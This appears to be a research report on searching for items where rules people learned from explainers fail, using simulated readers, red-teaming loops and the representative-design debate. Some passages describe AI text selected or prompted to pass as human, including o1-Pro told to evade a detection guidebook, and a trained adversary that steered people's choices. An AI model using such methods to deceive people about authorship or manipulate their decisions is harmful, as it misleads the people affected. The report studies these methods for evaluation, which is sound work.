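Some realistic items are hard for everyone. To allow for this, the program needs a second simulated reader, trained on the decisions of people who never saw the explanations. If *q*₀ is the probability that this reader gives, the program should look for the item with the largest value of

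*q*₀(*x*) − *q*₁(*x*)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Phishing page | *q*₀ | *q*₁ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock, but otherwise a perfect copy of a bank's page | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Padlock, with an obviously misspelt address | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

A program that minimised *q*₁ would choose the first page, which fools most people anyway, while one that maximised the difference would choose the second, which is far more likely to be a confirmed counterexample. The text-detection data can't support this kind of search, because everyone in that study had hints.

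The simulated reader also has to see each item the way people will see it. If people normally see an explanation with every item, the explainer has to write one for each candidate, and some failures will come from explanations that misread the item. To test a rule that people keep after the explanations stop, investigators should show the item alone and train the simulated reader on decisions people made about items shown alone.

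### Filtering, editing and generating

A program can get its candidates in three ways.

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter an existing pool | Items are real, and their answers may be on record | Finds only what the pool contains |
| Edit known items | Each new item has an original to compare it with | Several small edits can add up to a change in the correct answer |
| Generate new items | Can produce kinds of item that no pool contains | Somebody has to check that each item is realistic and settle its answer |

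Filtering works well for failures that are rare but present in the pool. If one item in 1,000 is a conflict item, a pool of 50,000 contains about 50, and a simulated reader can score the whole pool. But a pool from the same source as the original test may contain no conflict items.

The task can also rule out a search method. The polish rule from the text-detection study treats smooth writing as AI and rough writing as human, so it fails on rough AI posts and polished human posts. A language model can generate rough AI posts, and their authorship is certain. It can't generate polished human posts, and if it edits a human post, it's no longer clear who wrote the result. To find polished human posts, investigators would have to filter a pool of posts known to come from people, or pay people to write more.

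### Profiles selected to seem human

The clearest demonstration of filtering with people used language models that are now very old. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions. The 7,600 descriptions were the kind that Airbnb hosts, dating-site users and freelancers post. The AI texts came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on real profiles.

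In the three main experiments, with 4,000 people, half the profiles were AI-written and people identified the source 51.7% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor telling people after each answer whether they were right made a difference. But people agreed with one another slightly more often than if they had been guessing, which suggested that they relied on some of the same misleading cues.

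When the researchers asked people to explain a judgment, 40% of the answers mentioned content such as family and life experience, 28% mentioned grammar, and 24% mentioned tone. Because these explanations can be unreliable, the researchers also measured features of the profiles and checked which were associated with people's judgments and which with the true source. In this table, a number above 1 means profiles with more of the feature had higher odds of being judged AI, or of actually being AI.

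| Feature | Odds ratio for "judged AI" | Odds ratio for "was AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear link) |

People were right to take nonsense and repetition as signs of AI. A simple classifier that used only those two signs, as marked by a separate group of 1,300 people, identified the source 58.8% of the time. But people also took long words and bad grammar as signs of AI, though both were more common in human profiles, and took contractions as a sign of a human writer, though AI used them more. An AI profile with contractions and a mention of family is therefore a conflict item for someone who relies on these cues.

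The researchers then built two models to simulate readers' judgments. A statistical model based on the measured features correctly predicted 57.6% of people's judgments on profiles it had not seen, and a small language model trained on the judgments predicted 58.1%. The researchers generated many new AI profiles, scored them with these models, and kept the 20% that seemed most likely to pass as human. In each of three further experiments, 200 new people judged a random 100 of the selected profiles, 100 unselected AI profiles, and 100 profiles written by people.

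The new participants judged 65.7% of the selected AI profiles to be human, compared with 51.6% of the unselected ones and 51.7% of the profiles written by people. Jakesch and colleagues call the selected texts "more human than human". The rate was highest, at 71%, for the freelancers' profiles, where the researchers had combined both kinds of simulated reader.

A simulated reader with 58% accuracy was enough to choose profiles that shifted people's judgments by 14 points. Individual judgments of the same profile vary a great deal, so no model could predict them well. But if a cue moves many people a little in the same direction, choosing the profiles where such cues are strongest will move the average. An investigator therefore doesn't need a very accurate simulated reader to find a set of items that people do badly on. The experiments can't show which particular profiles worked, because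 each received only about four judgments.

The participants already used these cues before the study and had not learned them from explanations. The researchers suggest that media exposure and other social experience had shaped the cues. The search also targeted only AI profiles that seemed human, not human profiles that seemed like AI.

The cues may also have changed. Some of these participants took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor AI and others as a sign of a fallible person, with a slight lean towards AI overall. The text-detection study used hints based on the opposite rule, that mistakes suggest a human author. An investigator using a simulated reader trained on the 2023 judgments would now search for the wrong items.

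### Readers who resisted disguised AI text

Items that exploit common cues may not fool people who use better ones. In the study by Russell and colleagues, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing recognised 57% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged just over half of the human-written ones. Five frequent users recognised 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles, and each had a human counterpart with the same title.

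The researchers then made the task harder over four more batches of 60 articles. The first three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased GPT-4o articles, and OpenAI's o1-Pro, a stronger model at the time. For the last batch, they paid the five frequent users to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that would get past a reader who followed the guidebook.

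The majority vote of the five people was right on all 60 articles in this last batch. Four of the five still recognised between 87% and 100% of the AI articles, although one of the four now also flagged 23% of the human articles as AI. The fifth recognised none of the AI articles. This person had done well on the first three batches but recognised only 17% of o1-Pro's undisguised articles, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Many of the people who judged the dating and hosting profiles had relied on a similar cue.

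The majority vote stayed accurate partly because the five people looked for different things, such as overused words, invented names, the flow of the article and the sound of quotations. People who have learned from the same explainer may all rely on one cue. They would then make errors on the same items, and a majority vote wouldn't correct those errors.

The test was small and used models from 2024. The researchers generated the disguised articles from a written guide and didn't use a simulated reader to pick the most deceptive ones, so a more thorough search might have fooled more of the five.

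### Programs trained to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, went beyond selecting from a pool. They trained a neural network, the learner model, to imitate people's choices in a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the learner model towards a goal they had set, and tested it on new people. Training the adversary directly on people would have been too slow because it needed a very large number of practice rounds.

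The researchers did this for three tasks:

- **Two squares.** People repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether each choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the session. Its goal was to make people prefer one of them.
- **Go or no-go.** People pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and had to hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbol would appear, without changing how often it did, so as to cause as many errors as possible.
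- **Trust game.** Over ten rounds, people decided how much of 20 units to invest with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment and the partner returned some of it. The adversary played the partner. One version aimed to earn as much as possible and another to leave both players with equal earnings.

| Task | People used to train the learner model | New people | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
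| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% with no preference |
| Go or no-go | 770 | 139 | Made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 and 155 | The first version earned more than a partner who repaid at random, and the second narrowed the gap in earnings |

In the first task, the adversary assigned rewards to the target square until the person settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so the person never saw most of them. The researchers had not programmed this tactic.

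These results show that a program trained on a model of people can affect new people. But the adversary altered sequences of rewards, symbols and repayments rather than writing or selecting items for people to judge, and nobody taught the participants a rule through explanations. A search for failing items would need the same three stages with different material.

A search program may do no better than a person with a good idea. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry to a competition based on the same kind of two-choice task. They had no learner model, but guessed that people are drawn to regularity. They therefore rewarded the target option in a steady pattern with slowly growing gaps, and broke the pattern off whenever someone tried the other option. The 262 people given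 this design chose the target 69.8% of the time, the highest rate in the competition and almost the same as the trained adversary's rate in the earlier study. However, the competition's organisers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning* that designs based on quantitative models worked best. Investigators with a plausible guess about the taught rule should therefore try it alongside any automated search.

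An average can also hide people whom the adversary barely affects. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversarial rewards in the two-choice and go/no-go tasks and classed 36% of people as resistant. Earlier behaviour partly predicted who was susceptible. If recipients differ as much in how firmly they hold a taught rule, a simulated reader modelled on the average recipient may miss items that only the people who hold the rule most firmly get wrong.

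### Red-teaming by language models

A language model can also take over the writers' job. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make something fail in order to learn where it fails, and a program can do it in a loop. Take the earlier example of an explainer that teaches employees that they needn't file a tax return:

1. **Propose a rule.** The model reads the explanations and suggests that people will apply this to anyone who has an employer.
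2. **Write items.** It writes cases in which the rule should fail, such as an employee who lets a flat or sells crafts at weekends, and matching cases in which it should hold.
3. **Check the answers.** A second model, which hasn't seen the suspected rule, answers each case from the official guidance. The investigator drops cases on which the two models disagree and has an expert check a sample of the rest.
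4. **Test.** A simulated reader screens the cases, and people judge the ones that look most likely to mislead.
5. **Revise.** If people notice the flat but overlook the crafts, the model narrows the rule to small sideline earnings and writes more cases of that kind.

Several systems already run most of this loop against other models. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) has one model, the "scientist", propose open-ended tasks for another, the "subject", and assess the results. It found abilities as well as surprising failures on tasks people would consider trivial. *ProbeLLM* (2026) looks for recurring kinds of failure rather than isolated mistakes. It uses a tree search, which divides possible tests into branches and returns more often to the promising ones, and it relies on verifiable evidence to decide whether an answer is wrong.

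Answers are easiest to check when a computer can do it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested whether models could find inputs that make a faulty program give the wrong output, which running the code can confirm. Models from early 2025 often failed, but current models are much better at programming, so that finding is out of date. No program can settle every tax case or judge whether a claim in an article is misleading. In such cases, a confident error by the checking model could be mistaken for a failure by the recipients.

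AutoCog is the nearest equivalent to the whole loop with people. Jagadish and colleagues had language models choose pairs of products for which two theories of choice make different predictions. The aim was to find the theory that best predicts people's choices, whereas red-teaming is a search for items that people get wrong.

Exam writing comes closer to the second aim. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) trained a model to write wrong options that students would find tempting. They started with computing questions from a Korean learning platform, each answered by hundreds of students, and trained a ranker to predict which of two wrong options more students chose. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4o given the same kind of prompt. GPT-4o then wrote new wrong options, the ranker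 ranked them with the originals, and the researchers trained the generator to favor those near the top.

Lee and colleagues used this same ranker to judge whether their generator's options were more plausible than those of other systems. A generator trained on the ranker's preferences should score well on that measure even if it has learned to match those preferences and not to tempt students. The independent evidence comes from a test in which 15 college students answered 40 questions, each with wrong options from four different models. The researchers report that their options did well there too, but the sample was small.

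They also measured how well each question separated stronger students from weaker ones, and reported that their generator's questions did this better. The same check could be applied to items where a taught rule fails. If people who know the subject well answer an item correctly and recipients of the explanations don't, the item is probably not just badly worded.

None of these systems has been tried on people who learned a rule from an AI's explanations. It's unknown whether a language model would propose the rule that recipients actually follow, or whether the items it wrote would mislead them more than items from ordinary writers.

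### Items that mislead only the simulated reader

A search picks the items on which the simulated reader predicts the most errors. People do get some of these items wrong, but for others the prediction is wrong, and a harder search finds more of both kinds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recipients fail on 100 items in a pool of 10,000. A simulated reader flags 80 of these, but also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 items. Only 80 of the 575 flagged items, or about 14%, are real failures, even though the simulated reader classified about 95% of the pool correctly. Real failures are still about 14 times as common among the flagged items as in the whole pool, so filtering is useful as long as people then test the flagged items.

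Generated items carry a greater risk, because the program can produce items unlike any the simulated reader learned from. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary can push the learner model into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions will be poor. In their first task, the learner model chose the target square 76.4% of the time and people chose it 70%. Measured from the 50% baseline, people showed about three-quarters of the predicted effect. The researchers note that the use of different participants could also explain the gap.

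The adversary was also less successful against learners it had not been trained on. The adversary trained on the human learner model reached only 55.2% against a standard learning algorithm, and one trained on that algorithm reached 58.1% against the human learner model. An investigator who searches with a simulated reader that learns or decides differently from people could therefore find items that have little effect on real readers.

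*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much models and people can disagree about images found by a search. The study used four image classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to a picture. For each pair, a program adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier favoured one label, such as "lion", and the other favoured a different one, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 images.

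The classifiers predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time. The experiment's design forced the classifiers' average to be about 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each image always disagreed and people had to choose one of their two labels, so exactly one classifier matched each choice. The experiment still shows that people largely agreed about images that split the classifiers, and that none of the four classifiers consistently matched people's choices.

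Seventeen other classifiers that played no part in the search provide a fairer measure. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model left out of the search is therefore a useful check, but it can make some of the same mistakes as the models used in the search.

Shu and colleagues' simulated reader would need such checks too. Its accuracy is 71.0%, close to the 72.9% they calculate as the maximum for any model that doesn't know who is deciding. But they measured this on a random fifth of the posts, which is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on the strange posts a search might find.

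Another problem is that language models that simply play the part of a person can give different results from real people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published findings about people. Where people had shown an effect, half the simulated results showed none or the opposite. Excluding human effects close to zero, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and they were more often too large than too small. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) also found that methods for inferring a user's writing preferences looked better in simulation than with people. It concluded that, for people, the methods weren't worth the extra computing.

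Simulated participants can also be too accurate. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people and that simulated pupils show a "curse of knowledge". A search that uses such participants would miss items that they get right but people get wrong. Testing only the flagged items can't reveal those misses, so an investigator also has to give people some of the items the search passed as safe.

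Investigators can reduce these errors before they recruit anyone. They can search with one simulated reader, then drop items on which a second, built differently, predicts no failure. They can also avoid taking only the most extreme items. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, drew 100 profiles at random from the top 20%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest adding the new people's choices to the training data and repeating the search until the prediction holds. They expect this to work in many cases but didn't try it.

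### Items that fail by luck

Testing on people catches items that mislead only the simulated reader, but some items will fail by luck, just as they can when people write them. Suppose a search produces 1,000 items and ten people judge each. The investigator calls an item a failure if at least seven of the ten get it wrong. In fact, the true error rate is 30% on every item, with or without explanations. The probability that an item fails is

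P(7 or more errors) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 10

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of ten. The sum is about 0.0106, so about 11 of the 1,000 items will fail by chance. On those 11, people will have been wrong about 72% of the time, and nothing in the results will distinguish them from real failures. It would be easy to invent a reason why each one is misleading.

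Ten new people will each get about 30% of these items wrong, as they would with any other items. The chance that at least one of the 11 items fails again is about one in nine.

Retesting also works when some of the failures are real. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items have a true error rate of 80% and the other 980 have a rate of 30%.

| True error rate | Items | Expected to fail the first test | Expected to fail both |
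|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| 30% | 980 | 10.4 | 0.1 |

The second test reduces the share of apparent failures that are due to luck from more than a third to less than one in a hundred. Together, the two tests miss four or five of the 20 real failures, but an investigator can miss fewer by using more people per item.

The investigator should report only the error rate from the second test. Pooling the two tests would inflate the rate for items that failed the first test by chance. Such an item with a true error rate of 30% would show a pooled rate of about 51%.

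The second test needs far fewer decisions than the first, which took 10,000. About 28 items remain, so giving each to ten new people would add only 280. The investigator could also check whether the explanations caused the errors by giving each remaining item to 50 new people who have seen the explanations and 50 who haven't, which would take 2,800 decisions.

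## Whether hand-picked items are unfair to a rule of thumb

Retesting can confirm that an item misleads people, but not that the rule they followed is a bad one. People who choose restaurants by their reviews will eat some bad meals, and nobody could tell from a list of those meals whether reviews are worth reading. The developer of an explainer could object to any collection of failing items on the same grounds:

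1. A rule of thumb relies on a cue that is usually right in a certain environment.
2. The rule is good if it usually gives the right answer in that environment.
3. A search picks items because the cue misleads people on them, so those items aren't typical of the environment.
4. People's errors on the picked items therefore don't measure how good the rule is.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether it is unfair to test a rule of thumb on hand-picked items. Their debate concerns rules people pick up from everyday experience, so it applies only partly to rules learned from an explainer.

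### Brunswik's representative design

The objection goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained that psychologists chose their subjects carefully but not the situations they tested them in. His remedy was *representative design*, in which the experimenter draws situations at random from the environment where people normally make a judgement, or builds situations that preserve that environment's properties, such as which features tend to occur together.

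*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how Brunswik tried this in 1944. Over four weeks, an experimenter interrupted a student at 180 random moments in her daily life and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

The usual alternative is systematic design, in which the experimenter varies a few features and holds the rest constant, as in the pairs of web pages described earlier that differ only in the padlock. This makes causes easier to identify, but it can produce combinations of features that rarely occur outside the laboratory.

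Such combinations may also change how people decide. In one study that Dhami and colleagues review, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. Their ratings seemed to depend on 9 to 11 features when the pigs were invented combinations on paper, but on fewer than three when the experts saw photographs. But nine comparisons of this general kind gave mixed results. If unusual items make people look at more features, people might rely on a taught rule less during the test than in ordinary use, and the test could make the rule seem safer than it is.

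### Cue validity and the city questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, built a testable theory on Brunswik's idea. They studied questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Solingen or Heidelberg?" People who don't know the answer can look for a cue, such as whether only one of the cities has a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. The *validity* of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it can decide:

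cue validity = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

Here *R* is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right answer and *W* the number in which it points to the wrong one. (Strictly, Gigerenzer and colleagues call the true share "ecological validity" and use "cue validity" for the share a person expects. Their theory assumes that the two roughly match when people have enough experience of the environment.)

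For West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the validity of the football cue was 0.91 in the 1988/89 season. That figure counts only pairs in which exactly one city had a team. The 65 cities make 2,080 pairs, and with 18 teams in the league, the cue could apply to at most 18 × 47 = 846 of them, or about 41%. But the padlock rule gives an answer for every website, so its validity is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of conflict items.

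According to the theory, people try cues in order of validity, stop at the first one that distinguishes the two cities, and have confidence in their answer equal to that cue's validity. Someone who uses the football cue will be about 91% confident, and right about 91% of the time if the pairs are a random sample of those the cue can decide. Suppose a quiz writer instead picks 100 such pairs so that in half of them the smaller city has the team. The same person is still about 91% confident but gets only 50 right. The person looks badly overconfident, although neither the rule nor the person's trust in it has changed.

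Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 of the 65 cities at random and asked about all 300 possible pairs. They also asked 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment, with 97 new students, used 210 pairs from a new random sample of 21 cities.

| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
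|---|---|---|---|
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Selected questions, first experiment | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 points |
| Selected questions, second experiment | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 points |

In the first experiment, students who said they were certain were right 90.8% of the time about the random city pairs and 72.4% of the time about the selected questions.

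The students also seemed to know that quizzes contain trick questions. When asked how many of 50 selected questions they had answered correctly, they were off by only about one on average. For the random city pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine in 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare them to a wine taster whose friend likes to pour atypical bottles. The taster can be fairly sure about each wine and still expect to get several wrong.

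### Picked questions are also harder

The selected questions covered many topics and the random ones only city sizes, so the topic might have caused the difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with 50 city pairs that were as difficult as the selected questions. The students were overconfident about those too, so the topic probably wasn't the cause, but difficulty might have been. The selected questions were much harder than the random ones, and people are generally more overconfident on hard questions. In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that difficulty alone could explain the result.

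Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared results across studies for 95 selected sets of questions and 35 random ones. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people answered 64% of the selected questions correctly and 72% of the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore about nine percentage points for the selected sets and one for the random sets.

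Juslin and colleagues then compared only hard sets, matched so that people got 65% right on both the selected and the random ones. Overconfidence was ten points for the selected sets and five for the random ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference. Some overconfidence remained even with random sampling, and Harvey (1997) had already concluded that this happens when the questions are representative.

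Part of the remaining overconfidence may come from the confidence scale, which starts at 50% for a question with two possible answers. Griffin and Tversky asked people which of two US states had the higher level of education, and people were right 49% of the time. Nobody can report less than 50% confidence on this scale, so average confidence was bound to exceed accuracy.

The comparison has weaknesses. Juslin and colleagues counted a set as selected whenever its authors did not describe random sampling, and about half of the random sets came from their own laboratory. The studies also differed in many other ways.

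A direct test needs two random sets of questions that differ in difficulty. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports two attempts from around 1990. In the first, 56 participants in Germany compared pairs of German cities and pairs of US cities. Hoffrage, an author of the original theory, expected them to do much better on the German cities, which they knew far more about. They got 75.7% of the German pairs right and 76.0% of the US pairs. This result failed to support the theory's prediction that the two sets would differ in difficulty, and it made the intended test impossible.

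A colleague later suggested why. The participants had never heard of many of the US cities, which gave them a useful cue, because they could guess that a city they had heard of was larger than one they hadn't. Even a researcher who had helped write the theory misjudged how well people would do, so it is risky to estimate a rule's accuracy by reasoning alone.

The second attempt worked. A hundred students compared pairs randomly drawn from a list of 286 famous people. They were right 57.1% of the time about who had lived longer and 73.5% about who was born first. Overconfidence was 5.2 points on the harder questions and 3.3 on the easier ones, a much smaller gap than difficulty alone had usually produced.

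Hand-picking questions has a similar effect on hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe they would have known an answer after learning it. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw the correct answers and said which ones they would have chosen. With selected questions, 14 of 20 participants did better in hindsight than they had without the answers, compared with 3 of 20 with random questions.

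These studies support the objection's main point, that the way researchers choose questions can make people's judgement look considerably worse than it is in the environment the questions came from.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were known for problems that lead people into predictable errors. Gigerenzer argued that several of these errors disappear when researchers sample randomly or ask about frequencies instead of single cases. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that he had misrepresented their work and ignored contrary evidence.

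They accepted that deliberately choosing difficult or surprising questions can produce "spurious overconfidence", but denied that random sampling generally removes overconfidence. They cited studies in which people were overconfident about random pairs that were slightly harder than the city questions. They also cited overconfidence in predictions of recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, for which nobody had picked the cases to be misleading. The later work by Juslin and colleagues weakens the evidence from harder questions but doesn't bear on these predictions, because it covered only general knowledge.

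They also asked what a representative set of questions would be. It's easy to list all large German cities, but not all the questions someone could ask about politics or baseball. Brunswik had the same difficulty and conceded that his 1944 study lacked a precisely defined population of situations.

They designed the problems to learn how people reach a judgement, not to measure how often people go wrong. Errors can reveal this when correct answers can't. For example, a mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one. Its distance hasn't changed, so the haze must be affecting the judgement.

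They used the same approach with words. They asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of text would have *n* as the sixth letter, and how many would end in *-ing*. Every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its sixth letter, so the second number can't be larger than the first. Yet the median estimate was nearly three times as high for words ending in *-ing*. Kahneman and Tversky thought this happened because such words come to mind more easily, and people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Randomly chosen pairs of word types would rarely reveal this, because the type that is easier to recall is often the more common one.

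Researchers sympathetic to Brunswik have reached a similar view of designed items. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Hoffrage to find out which of eight strategies people used to choose the most profitable of four companies. Participants based their choices on features such as share capital and number of employees.

| | Random groups of companies | Picked groups |
|---|---|---|
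| How often two strategies predicted the same choice | 92% | 50% |
| Share of people's choices each strategy predicted | 79% to 83% | 33% to 66% |

With random groups, every strategy predicted people's choices about equally well, so the researchers couldn't tell which one people used. With groups picked to separate the strategies, they found that people tended to switch from weighing several features to a simpler strategy when they had little time. But if the researchers had used only the picked groups, they would have greatly underestimated how well the strategies predict ordinary choices, since their average accuracy fell from 81% to 51%. Dhami and colleagues conclude that the two designs complement each other.

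Random samples can also mislead us about how well people notice their own errors. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments in which people answered questions with two possible answers and their confidence was recorded. People were more confident when they were right on questions that most people got right, but more confident when they were wrong on questions that most people got wrong. A representative sample contains mostly questions of the first kind, so it makes confidence look like a reliable guide to accuracy. If the same is true of taught rules, recipients will feel surest on conflict items when they follow the rule and get the answer wrong, and a random sample will contain too few of those items to show it.

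### What the objection means for taught rules

The objection does show that we can't infer anything about recipients' average accuracy from the fact that they get 80% of the picked items wrong. In the invented example from the start of the report, recipients did just as badly on conflict items, yet their overall accuracy rose. A search that continues until it has found 50 failures will, given enough time, find them whether failures make up a tenth of all items or a millionth.

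Comparing people who have and haven't seen the explanations doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show how common the picked items are.

However, the objection gives no reason to doubt that the failures exist. If an explainer's developer says that people can safely rely on a rule for every website, one confirmed counterexample refutes the claim. How rare an error is may also matter less than how much harm it does. A rule might save a minute on each of 10,000 decisions and then lose someone's savings on one of them. Its average would be very good, but many people would still want to know about the exception.

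A developer also can't assume that the cue is usually right. Gigerenzer and colleagues were writing about people with long experience of the environment in which they used their cues. Someone who learns a rule from an explainer learns it from whatever items the developer happened to use. The test posts in the text-detection study, for example, represented the pool they came from, not the posts people meet online. By Brunswik's standard, such a test can make a rule look better than it is, just as a search for failures can make it look worse.

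A cue's validity can also change. Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledge that people who are well adapted to an environment can go wrong in predictable ways when it changes. One cue they mention is that a country's capital is likely to be larger than its other cities. This wasn't an especially good cue in West Germany, because Bonn was a modest capital, but after reunification it was right every time, because the capital was Berlin, the country's largest city. Bad spelling, in contrast, has become a less reliable sign that a message is a scam. A random sample of messages from last year would overstate how well the spelling rule works now, while a search might have found well-spelt scams before they became common.

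The objection to hand-picked items is weakest when somebody already chooses items to exploit the rule. The friend pours untypical wines for fun, and a criminal buys a certificate for a phishing page to make money. The pages that reach a victim are then not a random sample of websites, and a search for pages that defeat the padlock rule imitates the criminal's selection. The search may even be too easy a test if criminals have more time and money than the investigator. This argument doesn't apply where nobody gains from people's mistakes, as when someone identifies architectural styles on holiday.

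### Where a rule fails and how often

Researchers can search for the kinds of item on which a rule fails, then use a representative sample to estimate how common those items are and whether the explanations help overall. Neither method can replace the other, especially when failures are rare. Dhami and colleagues mention a simulation of group decisions in which a pattern researchers wanted to study appeared in only 456 of 300,000 random scenarios. At that rate, researchers would need about 33,000 random scenarios to get 50 useful ones, and a much smaller sample might contain none.

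The investigator also has to say what the sample represents, which is a practical version of Kahneman and Tversky's question about representative sets. Suppose an explainer teaches the padlock rule, and a search finds phishing pages with a padlock and a slightly misspelt address. On a random selection of such pages, people judge 75% correctly without the explanations and 35% with them. The selection is random because the pages that the search ranked highest are probably the worst of their kind. The investigator then estimates how common these pages are in two populations. All the numbers are invented.

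| | All sites people visit | Links in unexpected messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages of this kind | 0.3% | 30% |
| Extra errors on them per 1,000 decisions | 1.2 | 120 |
| Errors avoided on other pages per 1,000 decisions | 41 | 29 |
| Net effect of the explanations | about 40 fewer errors | about 91 more errors |

The table is based on the assumption that the explanations raise accuracy on all other pages by about 4.1 percentage points in both populations. A fuller study would measure this gain separately in each population and give a margin of error for the shares. For example, if the 0.3% came from 6 pages in a sample of 2,000, the true share could plausibly be between 0.1% and 0.7%.

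A developer who saw only the search result might withdraw explanations that help people with most of their browsing, while one who saw only the sample of all visited sites might recommend them for checking suspicious messages, where they would do more harm than good. Investigators should therefore report both results together, giving the error rates on the kind of item the search found alongside an estimate of how common that kind is in each setting where people will use the rule.

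## Telling a real counterexample from a contrived one

A confirmed counterexample can still be a poor reason to change an explainer. Suppose a tester wants to make the polish rule fail and asks a friend to write a post that sounds like a chatbot. People who read the hints might mistake it for AI text far more often than people who didn't, and the post would then meet all four conditions for a confirmed counterexample. But if nobody writes such posts outside the test, the developer has little to fix.

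A developer could abuse this argument, since almost any embarrassing failure can seem contrived to the person responsible for it. Investigators and developers therefore need to agree on criteria before they see the results.

### Enough to work out the answer

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical definition of one such criterion. Researchers had begun testing language models on kinds of sentence that were missing from the training data, and the models often failed. A failure could mean that the model had learned badly, or that the data didn't contain enough for any model to work out the answer. Geiger and colleagues call a test fair only if the training data were sufficient to work out the answer.

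Their definition applies to tasks that break down into a tree of steps, where each step uses the results of the steps below it. It relies on a very simple learner that sees the correct result of every step during training and memorises it. The training data are fair if this learner can then answer every possible item, which it can if the data show each step with every input that step can receive.

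Their small example uses sentences of the form "if A then B", which are false only when A is true and B is false. Here A is T (true) or F (false), and B is T or F preceded by "not", which reverses it, or "same", which leaves it alone. That makes eight sentences, four of which are for training:

| Training sentence | Value of the second part | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| if T then same F | F | F |
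| if T then not F | T | T |
| if F then not T | F | T |
| if F then same T | T | T |

The learner has never seen "if T then not T". But it has seen that "not T" gives F and that "if T then F" is false, so it can work out that the sentence is false. If we remove "if F then not T" from the training data, the test becomes unfair. The learner has then seen "not" only in "not F", which gives T, so it can't rule out that "not" always gives T.

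Geiger and colleagues used the same principle to build a much larger test that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their simple learner solved it perfectly, which proved that the data were sufficient. Four standard neural networks got only 47% to 54% of the test items right, and two networks designed for the task got 80% and 90%. The researchers could attribute these errors to the networks rather than the data. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, but the definition doesn't depend on them.

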